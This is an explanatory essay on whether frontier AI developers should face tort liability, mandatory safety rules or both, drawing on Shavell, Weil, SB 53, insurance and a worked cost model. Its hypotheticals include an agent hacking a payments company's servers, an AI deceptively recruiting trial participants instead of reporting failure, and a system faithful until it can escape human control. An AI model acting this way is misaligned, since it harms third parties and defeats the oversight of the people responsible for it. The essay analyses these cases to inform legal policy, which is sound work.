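# Mandatory auditable safety practices and legal liability for frontier AI: using both, or one in place of the other

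## What liability and safety rules each do

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A careless release can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, and lawmakers have two long-established tools for making developers careful. Safety rules legally require developers to follow stated practices before any harm occurs. Under liability, a court decides after the harm whether a developer must compensate the victims. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) treats the two as rival means of controlling accident risk, and much of the later argument about AI does the same.

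Lawyers call this branch of liability tort law. In the United States, judges make most of it, state by state, and it applies without an AI statute. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, calls it "an ambient legal phenomenon", present unless a law explicitly removes it, and no American law removes it for software. Safety rules need a legislature to act first, as California's did in September 2025 with SB 53. The main federal achievement so far is an accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026, which Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary.

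### One harm, two systems

A hypothetical case shows how liability and safety rules differ. A developer trains a frontier model and sells access to it. A bookkeeping-software company uses the model to build an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and sells it to small businesses to chase unpaid invoices. A building contractor tells the agent to recover $20,000 from a customer. The agent finds that the customer pays its bills through a regional payments company, breaks into that company's servers to force a transfer, and wrecks the ledger in the process. The payments company is offline for nine days and loses $4 million. It has no contract with the developer, the software company or the contractor, none of whom intended the break-in.

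The bookkeeping company is a deployer, meaning a firm that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, makes the same distinction between businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers and the companies that make the models. A company that sells a chatbot running on its own model is both a developer and a deployer. Who counts as a frontier developer depends on the statute. SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The statute uses "deploy" differently, to mean a developer making a frontier model available to a third party. SB 53 puts no duties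 on the bookkeeping company because it has not trained a model.

SB 53 requires large developers to act before release, though a California Assembly committee analysis called it "very light-touch". A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. By the day of release, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. So before the builder opened the agent, the developer should have published its approach to this kind of danger and run whatever tests its framework promised.

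If the developer skipped one of those tests, California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, even if the agent hurt no one. The payments company cannot bring that suit. If the developer ran every test it had promised and the agent broke in anyway, the developer has kept the rule and owes no penalty, regardless of any damage to the ledger.

To recover its $4 million, the payments company has to sue on its own behalf, which SB 53 still allows. The ordinary claim is negligence, which makes a defendant liable only if it took less than reasonable care. A claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes these elements as remarkably consistent from state to state.

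Duty of care is the easy part of a negligence claim to establish. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

Breach is harder to prove. The payments company must show that the developer left out a precaution that a reasonably prudent developer would have taken. The court will weigh how foreseeable the danger was, how serious the harm could have been, and how burdensome the precaution would have been. The skipped test helps the payments company here because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, provided that the legislature meant the statute to protect against that sort of harm. A defence lawyer would certainly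 argue that SB 53 was meant to prevent billion-dollar catastrophes, not a $4 million loss. Failing to follow industry standards also counts against a defendant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that a company that publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and commits to a safety standard strengthens the case that reasonable care requires meeting that standard. Compliance helps the defence, but by default it does not rule out liability.

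To prove causation, the payments company would have to show that the missing test would have revealed this behaviour and that the developer would then have fixed it. The court would have to decide how much the bookkeeping company's own instructions to the agent contributed. The payments company may struggle even to learn that an AI system caused the damage. Courts also tend to refuse compensation for injuries the defendant could not have foreseen, and nobody yet knows how they will apply that rule to a model able to attempt almost anything.

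The general duty of care protects people and property, and the duties covering other kinds of injury are more limited. Of the company's $4 million in losses, its lawyers will probably find it easier to recover for the ruined servers than for the nine days of lost trade.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Strict liability removes breach from that list. The defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts have long applied this standard to what they call abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the stock examples of a neighbour's dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger, and he thinks developing frontier AI should also count. Judges might agree, since only a handful of firms do it and the risks could prove unusually large. But they rarely add activities to this category, and they typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly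 liable for a dangerous object that has left its control. A legislature could impose strict liability sooner. Under a 2025 Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, the developer would have to pay if the payments company proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the builder nor the bookkeeping company intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

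Product liability law covers injuries from products, and the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines product liability as the liability of a manufacturer or seller to a buyer or third party. Under its strict form, the claimant must prove that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused an injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*. In practice, the law is stricter in some states and closer to negligence in others. Whether it applies to an AI model depends largely on whether the model is a "product". In 2024, software usually didn't count as one unless it came inside a physical object. That may be changing. In 2025, a federal judge allowed a mother's suit over her son's death, which included product liability claims, to go forward against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI.

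*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) models how much a firm spends on care under strict liability and under negligence. In the model, x is what the firm spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident does. Care and accidents together cost society x + p(x)h on average, and x* is the spending that minimises this sum. Under strict liability, the firm pays for its care and for any harm, so it minimises the same sum and chooses x*. Under negligence, the court sets the required care at x*. The firm again chooses x*, because it risks paying for the whole harm if it spends less and gains nothing if it spends more.

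The two standards differ in their effect on how much a firm does, rather than on how carefully it does it. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care is not liable for the harm it still causes, so it does more of the activity than it should. Weil expects this to matter a good deal for AI. When a driver in a heavy SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He predicts that judges will likewise ask whether a developer used the established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

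Negligence also requires a court to know more than strict liability does. Instead of looking only at the harm, the court must work out the right level of care and then find out what the firm did, which is hard when much of the relevant conduct took place inside a laboratory.

### What an outsider can check

In this debate, care means anything a firm spends money or effort on to make harm less likely or less severe. An observable practice is a form of care that an auditor, regulator or court can confirm took place. For example, they can check the logs to see whether a developer ran a stated set of hacking tests on the finished model before release. They can also check whether it restricted access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) to a short list of staff.

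Unobservable care is care that outsiders cannot confirm. An auditor cannot learn from the same logs how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave, or whether they stopped at the first reassuring result. It is also hard for an auditor to tell whether the engineer who read a strange transcript considered it carefully or dismissed it. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

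A legislature can usefully require only what somebody can check. A statute could require firms to "test thoroughly", but an inspector would still end up counting tests. Negligence has much the same weakness, because a court cannot hold a defendant to a form of care it cannot observe. Under strict liability, the firm pays whenever harm occurs, so it gains from every precaution that prevents harm, including those nobody else can observe.

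Suppose, using invented numbers, that a standard set of hacking tests costs a developer $1 million and reduces expected harm by $3 million. Having senior engineers investigate every odd result costs $2 million more and reduces expected harm by another $5 million. Both are worth doing. A safety rule can require the tests. A developer facing only negligence suits would also run them, because they protect it in court, but it has no such reason to spend $2 million on investigations whose value a judge couldn't recognise. Under strict liability, the investigations would save the developer $5 million in expected damages, so it would fund them. This assumes the developer expects to pay for all the harm it causes. If it expects to pay for only a third, the investigations would save it about $1.7 million, less than they cost, so it would not fund them.

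Richer economic models do not all favour a single tool. In Bhole and Wagner (2008), *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care*, firms can take both kinds of care but are unsure whether a court will make them pay. The paper finds that using a safety rule and strict liability together can improve on either alone, even for firms rich enough to pay any judgment. Che (2016), *Eliciting Multi-Dimensional Care through Liability and Regulation*, allows for out-of-court settlements and vague legal standards. In this model, moving to negligence may have a perverse effect on unobserved care, while some vagueness in the standard can help. Both models use simplified firms, and nobody has tested their results on AI developers.

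Liability may also discourage developers from looking for dangers, a kind of care that is hard for outsiders to observe. A developer that investigates a danger and writes down what it found has created evidence for a future claimant. Van der Merwe and colleagues saw this as a defect of negligence and listed strict liability among the possible remedies, since a claimant who need not prove carelessness has less use for such records. Ramakrishnan, one of the three co-authors, is more pessimistic in a later article of his own. He expects the threat of lawsuits to deter developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately fix this. If he is right, the simple argument that strict liability encourages every kind of hidden care needs an exception for investigating risks, the kind society relies on most, because developers are usually the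 first in a position to discover what their models can do.

### The main positions

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. It fills the gap until a proper regulatory regime exists, then supports that regime. If they had to choose one tool, they would probably choose regulation.

Weil, a law professor, instead considers liability the most suitable tool for many of the most pressing AI risks, especially where the victims, like the payments company, are not the developer's customers and so cannot punish carelessness by taking their business elsewhere.

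Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, argued in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that existing tort law is not ready to handle AI. He warned that judges without technical training could steer the technology in unintended directions and that each of the fifty states could impose different demands, which he wants Congress to prevent. By contrast, Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that Representative Lori Trahan had proposed a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

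Frazier and Weil both start from the fact that people don't yet agree on how dangerous these systems are or what good practice looks like. Frazier concludes that courts should not improvise the standards. Weil replies that legislators are no better placed to write them in advance, whereas a court applying strict liability can wait for an actual injury and award damages for it. Weil's argument is the stronger one for harms the size of the payments company's, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe, because everyone hopes to prevent the injury rather than wait for it.

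Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, in return for protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of a model. The builder in the invented case did not misuse the model, so this protection would probably not cover the developer there. Where the protection did apply, the private body could certify only the precautions it was able to check, and the developer would lose whatever incentive the threat of a lawsuit had given it to take others.

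## Finding where liability alone falls short

Liability makes a developer careful only if somebody would sue after the harm, win, and be able to collect enough money. In his 1984 comparison of liability and safety rules, Shavell named four factors that determine which suits an activity: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. He thought lawmakers had broadly chosen sensibly by leaving the typical accident mainly to the courts and directly restricting serious hazards to health and the environment.

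A lawmaker has to run the tests separately on each kind of harm, because frontier AI as a whole belongs in neither group. The payments company's $4 million loss is much like a typical accident, while the release of a pathogen with a model's help would be more like the worst kind of pollution.

### Who knows more about the risk

Liability does better on this test. To write a good safety rule, a regulator must know which precautions are worth their cost. Strict liability leaves that judgement to the firm. Weil argues that frontier developers understand the abilities and weaknesses of their systems far better than regulators do. He doubts that any rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some capability level could ensure safety.

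Anthropic made a related point to lawmakers in 2024 about SB 1047, SB 53's liability-focused predecessor, which California's governor vetoed. It said the state should not prescribe best practices in AI safety because they were still a matter of original research. It proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its own safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm. Weil agreed that the state should not prescribe practices but disagreed with the proposed liability rule. If nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, a developer can follow best practice and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The careful choice might be to hold the model back until the techniques improve. A developer has a financial reason to do that only if it expects to pay for the blackout even when it has followed best practice.

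But even a developer that knows more than the regulator may not know enough. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds overconfidence in the frontier AI industry, which is young and full of venture-backed startups. In a hypothetical case, a founder who puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000 will respond to liability as if the damages were a hundredth of their true size. The developer's informational advantage also depends on its willingness to investigate, which Ramakrishnan expects lawsuits to discourage.

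### Whether anyone would sue

A victim who never learns what caused the damage cannot sue the developer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses a generative AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware to exploit it. The victim may never discover that AI played any part. A car crash involving AI is hard to hide, but no law requires companies to report many other kinds of AI incident, and most of those probably stay private.

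Some victims know what happened but have no claim worth bringing. Shavell notes that nobody will sue over a harm smaller than the cost of the suit, even if a precaution costing a hundredth of that harm would have prevented it. If an agent overcharges a million customers by $20 each (invented numbers again), it does $20 million of harm, but no single customer will hire a lawyer over $20, so the developer pays nothing unless the customers can join their claims.

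In other cases the law gives nobody a claim. Weil concedes that no one could bring a tort suit over election interference or the spread of misinformation, although he is sceptical about how large those risks are. He also describes a lab that publishes details of an advanced system, helping its rivals catch up and pushing the leading labs into hasty releases. If one of those releases hurts someone, the victim has no plausible case against the lab that published the details. Even a claimant with a good case may fail to collect from a foreign developer that keeps few assets in the country.

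When injurers sometimes escape liability, economists' standard correction is to raise damages. If q is the probability that a firm will have to pay for a harm h, the court should set damages at h/q. A developer held liable for one in four harms would pay four times the harm in that case, and its expected payment would again equal h. This works reasonably well for harms that victims can sometimes trace to the developer, provided the court can estimate q. It doesn't help with election interference, where q is zero, and it fails if the developer cannot afford the larger award.

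### What each system costs to run

Shavell reports estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect even firms that never hurt anyone.

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, shows how much less it can cost to enforce negligence liability than regulation. In his example, a sprinkler system costs a restaurant $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, so it prevents $3,000 of expected harm. A regulator checks every restaurant for sprinklers, at $500 each. A court makes the same $500 check only after a fire. Since restaurants facing negligence suits install the sprinklers, only 1% of them have a fire, and the expected cost of checking falls to $5 per restaurant. *Product Safety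 Regulation and the Law of Torts* similarly rates tort the more effective tool for very improbable events, because writing and enforcing rules takes so much time and money.

In the sprinkler example, Shavell deliberately assumes that the restaurant could pay $100,000 after a fire, to isolate the question of cost. He says that in practice, firms' inability to pay and the difficulty of proving causation may tip the balance towards regulation. On cost alone, a lawmaker might also leave AI catastrophes to the courts, because one is very improbable in any given year. But the cost of inspections matters less in an industry with a handful of frontier developers than in one with many thousands of restaurants.

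### Whether the developer could pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the court awards $30,000 or $100,000. The injurer therefore ignores any harm beyond the value of its assets.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on a frontier developer. A firm has $30 billion in assets, no insurance, and a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $300 billion of harm. A precaution costing $100 million a year would halve that chance.

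| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Expected damages the firm pays | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million |

The precaution would gain society $150 million a year at a cost of $100 million, so society would still benefit if a regulator spent less than $50 million a year checking that the firm had taken it. But the firm would save only $15 million by spending the $100 million, so it declines. A firm could make this choice without being reckless or badly informed, even if the courts worked perfectly.

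The firm expects to pay for only 10% of the harm it causes. This fraction is its liable share, and escapes from suit and failures of proof reduce it further. If victims of the catastrophe had only an even chance of winning, the share would fall to 5%. Under strict liability, a firm takes a precaution if

liable share > cost of the precaution ÷ expected harm it prevents

Here the right-hand side is 100/150, or two-thirds. The firm would need more than $200 billion in assets before liability alone persuaded it.

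A firm's liable share can differ from one kind of harm to another. The same developer could easily pay the payments company's $4 million. If victims of that sort of break-in win half the time, its share is 50%. That is enough to justify the hacking tests in the earlier example, which needed a share above a third, and the unobservable investigations, which needed more than 40%. It is therefore not very useful to ask whether frontier developers are judgment-proof in general. A $30 billion firm could pay for SB 53's billion-dollar catastrophe thirty times over. It could not pay for the deaths of a million people, which Weil expects would bankrupt the responsible company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. A court could also collect only what the developer had left after the disaster, and a catastrophe caused by its main product would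 presumably destroy much of its value.

The 10% figure is too high for precautions that make a disaster smaller instead of rarer. If the firm installed controls that limited the damage to $100 billion, society would save $200 million a year in expected harm, but the firm would save nothing because it would go bankrupt either way.

Shavell shows that a firm too poor to pay for all the harm it might cause has a stronger incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability, because due care ends its liability instead of only making it less likely. Suppose the precaution cost $25 million instead of $100 million and a court would treat it as due care. Under strict liability the firm would still save only $15 million by taking the precaution, so it would refuse. Under negligence it would save the whole $30 million, so it would agree. The case for strict liability in the previous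 section, which rested on its effect on unobservable care, is therefore weaker for observable practices at firms that cannot pay.

Even a careful firm may run a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. If the model earned the firm $100 million a year and the firm expected to pay $30 million in damages, it would run the model even though the expected harm is $300 million. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) notes that a safety rule doesn't solve this problem either, because a firm that obeys the rule still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. He concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better for society than using either alone. People who would rather keep liability at the centre have instead proposed several ways to make firms pay for a larger share of the harm they cause.

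### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable disaster. The court would compensate the victim and add punitive damages to reflect the risk of the larger disaster.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly and, instead of reporting this, manipulates people into joining. Some fall ill and sue. The drug company never wanted the system to deceive anyone, and a more capable system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. The break-in at the payments company is similar, since nobody told the agent to attack a server.

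If there are N near misses for each catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do harm H, then punitive damages must average H/N per near miss for the developer to pay for the whole risk. A court can collect at most M per award, so punitive damages can cover catastrophes only up to N × M. Weil writes that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, they can address harms a thousand times the maximum insurable value. With 10, he thinks they are unlikely to make developers reduce the most extreme risks.

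If the invented developer has 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, it has about one a year and pays an award of $300 million for each. Its expected yearly payment then equals the expected yearly harm, so the $100 million precaution is worth buying if it also halves the near misses. With 10 near misses per catastrophe, the developer has one a century, and the award must be $30 billion, which is everything the firm owns. With fewer than 10, the award would have to be more than the firm could pay.

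The condition that the precaution must also halve the near misses is a serious weakness. A developer could reduce its bill by training away the clumsy misbehaviour that leads to lawsuits without reducing the rarer danger. Weil himself raises the possibility of a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. If such systems are the most dangerous, they may also produce the fewest near misses.

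Courts would also have to set damages for a disaster that did not occur. In the example, a judge would be asked to approve $300 million on top of a $4 million loss. If the court underestimated the chance of catastrophe by a factor of ten, the award would be ten times too low. Weil, a leading advocate of liability, says researchers still need to develop methods for making such estimates. He also accepts that, if near misses turn out to be unlikely, governments may have to consider requiring approval before models are released, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. This concession matters because nobody can know in advance how many near misses there will be.

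### Compulsory insurance

A developer that cannot pay for a catastrophe could insure against one, but it has little reason to. At a fair price, meaning a premium equal to the expected payout, cover for the full $300 billion would cost the invented firm $300 million a year. Without insurance, it expects to pay $30 million a year. Nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Shavell finds that a firm indifferent to risk will buy no cover in this position, so the government would have to require it.

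The requirement makes the firm more careful only if the insurer can check what precautions the firm takes. If the insurer can confirm that the firm takes the $100 million precaution, it can cut the premium from $300 million to $150 million. The firm then saves $150 million by spending $100 million, just as society does. If the insurer cannot tell, the premium stays the same either way, and the firm has no financial reason to spend anything on care. The firm may then take less care than it would without insurance. An uninsured firm would spend $10 million on a precaution that saves it $15 million in expected damages, but a fully insured firm whose insurer cannot check would not.

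Shavell gives the example of a nuclear power company whose insurer can verify its safety devices but not how well it trains its operators. Compulsory insurance can therefore restore an AI developer's incentive to adopt practices the insurer can observe, such as the hacking tests, but it may weaken the incentive to take care where the insurer can't observe it. Insurers usually reduce that weakening by leaving the customer to pay part of any loss.

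Insurance has one advantage even when the insurer can't observe what the developer does. Under strict liability, the $300 million premium makes the developer count the full expected harm as a business cost. A firm that would earn only $100 million from the model would no longer want to run it.

Shavell considers other ways to make more money available to pay a judgment. A legislature could let only firms with enough assets do the dangerous work, but this would exclude a firm that is able and willing to pay for the expected harm just because it could not pay for the worst case. The legislature could also make parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause, which helps if the parent has its own money at risk and can control what the subsidiary does.

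The greatest practical difficulty is finding an insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that a few companies supply the models that many others depend on, so a single failure could produce claims from many policyholders at once. Insurers stay solvent by spreading risks that mostly do not occur at the same time. When they met the same problem in cyber insurance, where an attack on Windows or Amazon Web Services could hit customers everywhere, they limited how much risk they took on and kept deductibles high. A legislature might respond by requiring only as much coverage as insurers would sell. If that were $1 billion, victims of the $300 billion catastrophe could collect only $31 billion instead of $30 billion.

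### Insurers as private regulators

Some scholars hope insurers will do more than pay claims, since an insurer that stands to lose money has reason to audit its customers, refuse cover to careless ones, pay for safety research, and even lobby for stricter laws. Trout examines when this works. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, meaning customers take less care because someone else bears the loss, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect.

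In Trout's framework, the possible benefit of insurance depends on how badly firms behave without it. Inability to pay is the best-known reason for bad behaviour, but Trout finds others in the frontier AI industry that would affect even a firm able to pay every judgment. Safety research has high initial costs, and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Developers are racing for market share. One company's accident could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did to nuclear power, yet the company taking the risk bears only part of that damage.

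Trout expects insurers to be most useful for catastrophic accidents that hurt people outside the developer's market. Insurers have less to add when a product fails its customers, who can leave. But insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, so Trout does not expect the market to solve the problem unaided. Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement for the few major developers to insure against catastrophe, designed to bring about a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

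Schwarcz and Wolff are much less hopeful, and they base their argument on an existing market, cyber insurance. They judge that in more than two decades, insurers' efforts have done little to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks. Insurers began with poor data because the law did not require companies to report most incidents other than breaches of personal data. The data they gathered went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them so badly that they doubled or tripled many premiums.

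Insurers also failed to measure how careful their customers were. Most relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less. Even after an attack, insurers did not always learn which safeguards had been in place, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes preferred not to record this information in case of a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that, under these conditions, insurers limit their customers' liability more than their risk.

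Trout's specialised insurer would avoid some of these problems. It would have no competitors offering an easier questionnaire, and with only a few customers it could afford to employ people who understand the technology. But it would still have almost no catastrophes to learn from, and experts would still disagree about which precautions work. A mutual would have another problem, because the companies it inspects would own it. The cyber record is therefore strong evidence against leaving the job to ordinary competing insurers, but weaker evidence against Trout's design, which nobody has yet tried with AI.

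Either way, the insurer needs something that liability alone does not provide. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of SB 53's focus on reporting because it could begin to supply the missing data. Trout's scheme needs a law that makes cover compulsory. An insurer that then covers only firms with certain safeguards is in effect writing a safety rule, but unlike a regulator, it loses money if it chooses the wrong safeguards.

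### A checklist for sorting harms

A lawmaker can apply the tests to a particular harm in this order:

1. Would a victim learn that the AI system was responsible, and have a claim worth bringing? If not, liability has little effect.
2. Could the developer pay if the harm happened at its full size? If not, divide what a court could collect by the harm.
3. Multiply that fraction by the chance that a claim succeeds. This gives a rough liable share. Is it larger than the cost of the precaution divided by the expected harm it prevents? If so, strict liability is probably enough for that precaution.
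4. If the share is too small, could higher damages make up the difference without exceeding what the developer can pay?
5. If they could not, can an outsider check the precaution? If so, a regulator or an insurer can require it.

| Harm | What limits liability | How well liability works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crash of a self-driving car | Little: the harm is visible, and insurers can collect data | Well |
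| Break-in like the one at the payments company | The victim may not discover the AI system's role | Fairly well, and better if damages allow for escapes |
| Small overcharges to a million customers | No single claim is worth bringing | Poorly, unless customers can join their claims |
| Malware that an attacker writes with AI help | Victims seldom trace it to a model | Poorly, until someone can trace it |
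| Election interference | Nobody has a claim | Not at all |
| A $300 billion catastrophe with frequent near misses | The developer can pay only a fraction | Possibly, with punitive damages that courts can estimate |
| A $300 billion catastrophe without warning | The developer can pay only a fraction | Poorly |

The worst case is a catastrophe that comes without warning and that only care outsiders cannot observe could prevent. The developer is liable for too small a share of the harm to have enough reason to take that care, and neither a regulator nor an insurer can usefully require it.

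## Calculating whether a safety rule adds to liability or displaces it

When a developer is liable for too small a share of the harm it causes, a regulator can require precautions that an outsider can check. The rule may also change how much the developer spends on precautions nobody can check. The rule adds to liability if the developer keeps taking those precautions, but if the developer drops them, it displaces some of the care that liability produced, and society may end up worse off. A legislature can also displace liability openly, by giving immunity to firms that comply. A small model with two precautions covers all these cases.

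### Two precautions

A firm can take an observable practice, A, such as a standard set of hacking tests, and some unobservable care, B, such as having senior engineers investigate odd results. It can take both, either or neither. Write p(A,B) for the yearly chance of an accident given those choices, H for the harm an accident does, and s for the firm's liable share. Society bears the cost of the precautions plus all the expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm bears the cost of the precautions plus its share of that harm:

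society's cost = cost of care + p(A,B) × H

firm's cost = cost of care + s × p(A,B) × H

The numbers that follow are invented. An accident does $100 million of harm, A costs $3 million a year, B costs $1 million a year, and the liable share is 0.5. Each percentage point of accident risk therefore costs society $1 million a year and the firm $500,000.

| Precautions taken | Chance of an accident | Society's cost | Firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost with immunity |
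|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $10m | $5m | $0 |
| A only | 6% | $9m | $6m | $3m |
| B only | 7% | $8m | $4.5m | $1m |
| Both | 3% | $7m | $5.5m | $4m |

With no rule and no liability, the firm pays nothing for accidents, so it takes neither precaution and society bears $10 million a year.

Suppose the legislature requires A and grants immunity in return. The firm takes A because it must. B would cost it another $1 million and save it nothing, so it stops at A, at a cost to society of $9 million.

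Under strict liability alone, the firm takes B, which costs $1 million and saves $1.5 million in expected damages. It leaves out A, which would cost $3 million and save only $2 million. The cost to society is $8 million.

Under both the rule and strict liability, the firm must take A, and it also takes B because B still saves it $1.5 million. Society's cost falls to $7 million, the lowest in the table.

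So the rule is worth having in this case, but only alongside liability. A legislature that replaced strict liability with the rule would raise society's cost from $8 million to $9 million, even if every firm complied perfectly. An inspector would find nothing wrong, because the loss comes entirely from firms taking less of the care that inspectors cannot see. Added to liability, the rule saves only $1 million a year, so it stops being worthwhile if checking compliance costs more than that.

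### Changing the liable share

B reduces the firm's expected damages by s × $3 million and costs $1 million, so the firm takes it only if s is above one third. A reduces them by s × $4 million and costs $3 million, so the firm takes it voluntarily only if s is above three quarters. These two thresholds determine society's cost under each regime:

| Liable share | Rule with immunity | Strict liability alone | Rule and strict liability |
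|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | $9m | $10m | $9m |
| Between 1/3 and 3/4 | $9m | $8m | $7m |
| Above 3/4 | $9m | $7m | $7m |

At a share of 0.2, for instance, B would cost the firm $1 million and save it $600,000, so the firm takes only the precautions the rule requires, whether or not victims can sue. Immunity therefore doesn't change how much care the firm takes, but victims lose the compensation they would have won. At a share of 0.8, the firm takes both precautions without a rule, so inspecting it would waste money.

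Higher damages can make the rule unnecessary if the share is low because many victims never sue, but not if it is low because the firm cannot pay.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a frontier model, and a lawmaker who waited for them would never act. But the lawmaker can still do much of the assessment by asking whether the firm would take A without being required to, and whether B would still pay for itself once the firm had A. The second question is easy to answer in the example so far, because B reduces the risk by three percentage points with or without A, but precautions often affect each other's value.

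### Substitutes and complements

Reinshagen (2010), in the Munich doctoral dissertation *Standards and Incentives in Safety Regulation*, studies a model very close to this one, with one observable and one unobservable kind of care and a firm that pays for only part of the harm. Reinshagen calls the two kinds of care independent if the amount of one doesn't change how useful the other is, substitutes if more of one makes the other less useful, and complements if more of one makes the other more useful. In the extreme case of substitutes, either of two safety systems can prevent the accident alone, so the second matters only when the first fails. In the extreme case of complements, both systems must work to prevent the accident.

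A and B become substitutes if one number in the first table changes, so that the two together bring the risk down to 5.5% instead of 3%. A might be a hard block on the model's access to outside networks, and B might be staff monitoring of what the model does there. B still lowers the risk by three percentage points on its own, but by only half a point once A is in place. Under strict liability alone, the firm adopts B, as before, and society's cost is $8 million. If the law also requires A, keeping B would save the firm $250,000 but cost it $1 million, so the firm drops B and society's cost rises to $9 million.

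A regulator could easily miss this because A passes a cost-benefit test by itself, preventing $4 million of expected harm for $3 million. But the firm was already taking B, and A is poor value compared with B. A regulator who sees only observable practices would have no way of knowing this.

The same rule helps if the liable share is 0.2. The firm then takes neither precaution under liability alone, so requiring A lowers society's cost from $10 million to $9 million. Taking only B would still be best, at $8 million, but no available tool can bring that about.

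To make A and B complements, we change a different number in the first table. A alone now reduces the risk only to 8%, while both together still reduce it to 3%. This fits hacking tests whose results are of little use until somebody investigates them. B removes three percentage points without A and five with it. We assume the liable share is 0.25.

| Regime | What the firm takes | Society's cost |
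|---|---|---|
| Neither instrument | Neither | $10m |
| Rule with immunity | A only | $11m |
| Strict liability alone | Neither | $10m |
| Rule and strict liability | Both | $7m |

Here the rule with immunity is worse than no law, because the firm pays $3 million for tests that prevent only $2 million of harm. Liability alone achieves nothing, because B would save the firm only $750,000, too little to make it worth taking. Once the law requires A, B saves the firm $1.25 million and becomes worth taking. This case most strongly favors using both instruments over replacing one with the other.

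Reinshagen lets the regulator choose how strict to make the rule, instead of only whether to have one. Translated into the terms used here, the best rule satisfies

cost of a slightly stricter A = harm it prevents directly + (1 − s) × harm prevented by the extra B it brings out

When A and B are substitutes, the last term is negative because a stricter A reduces B. The firm already weighs its own share of the harm, s, when it chooses B, so the factor (1 − s) limits the term to the gain from reducing the rest. If A and B are independent, the last term is zero and the regulator can set A at its ideal level without considering B.

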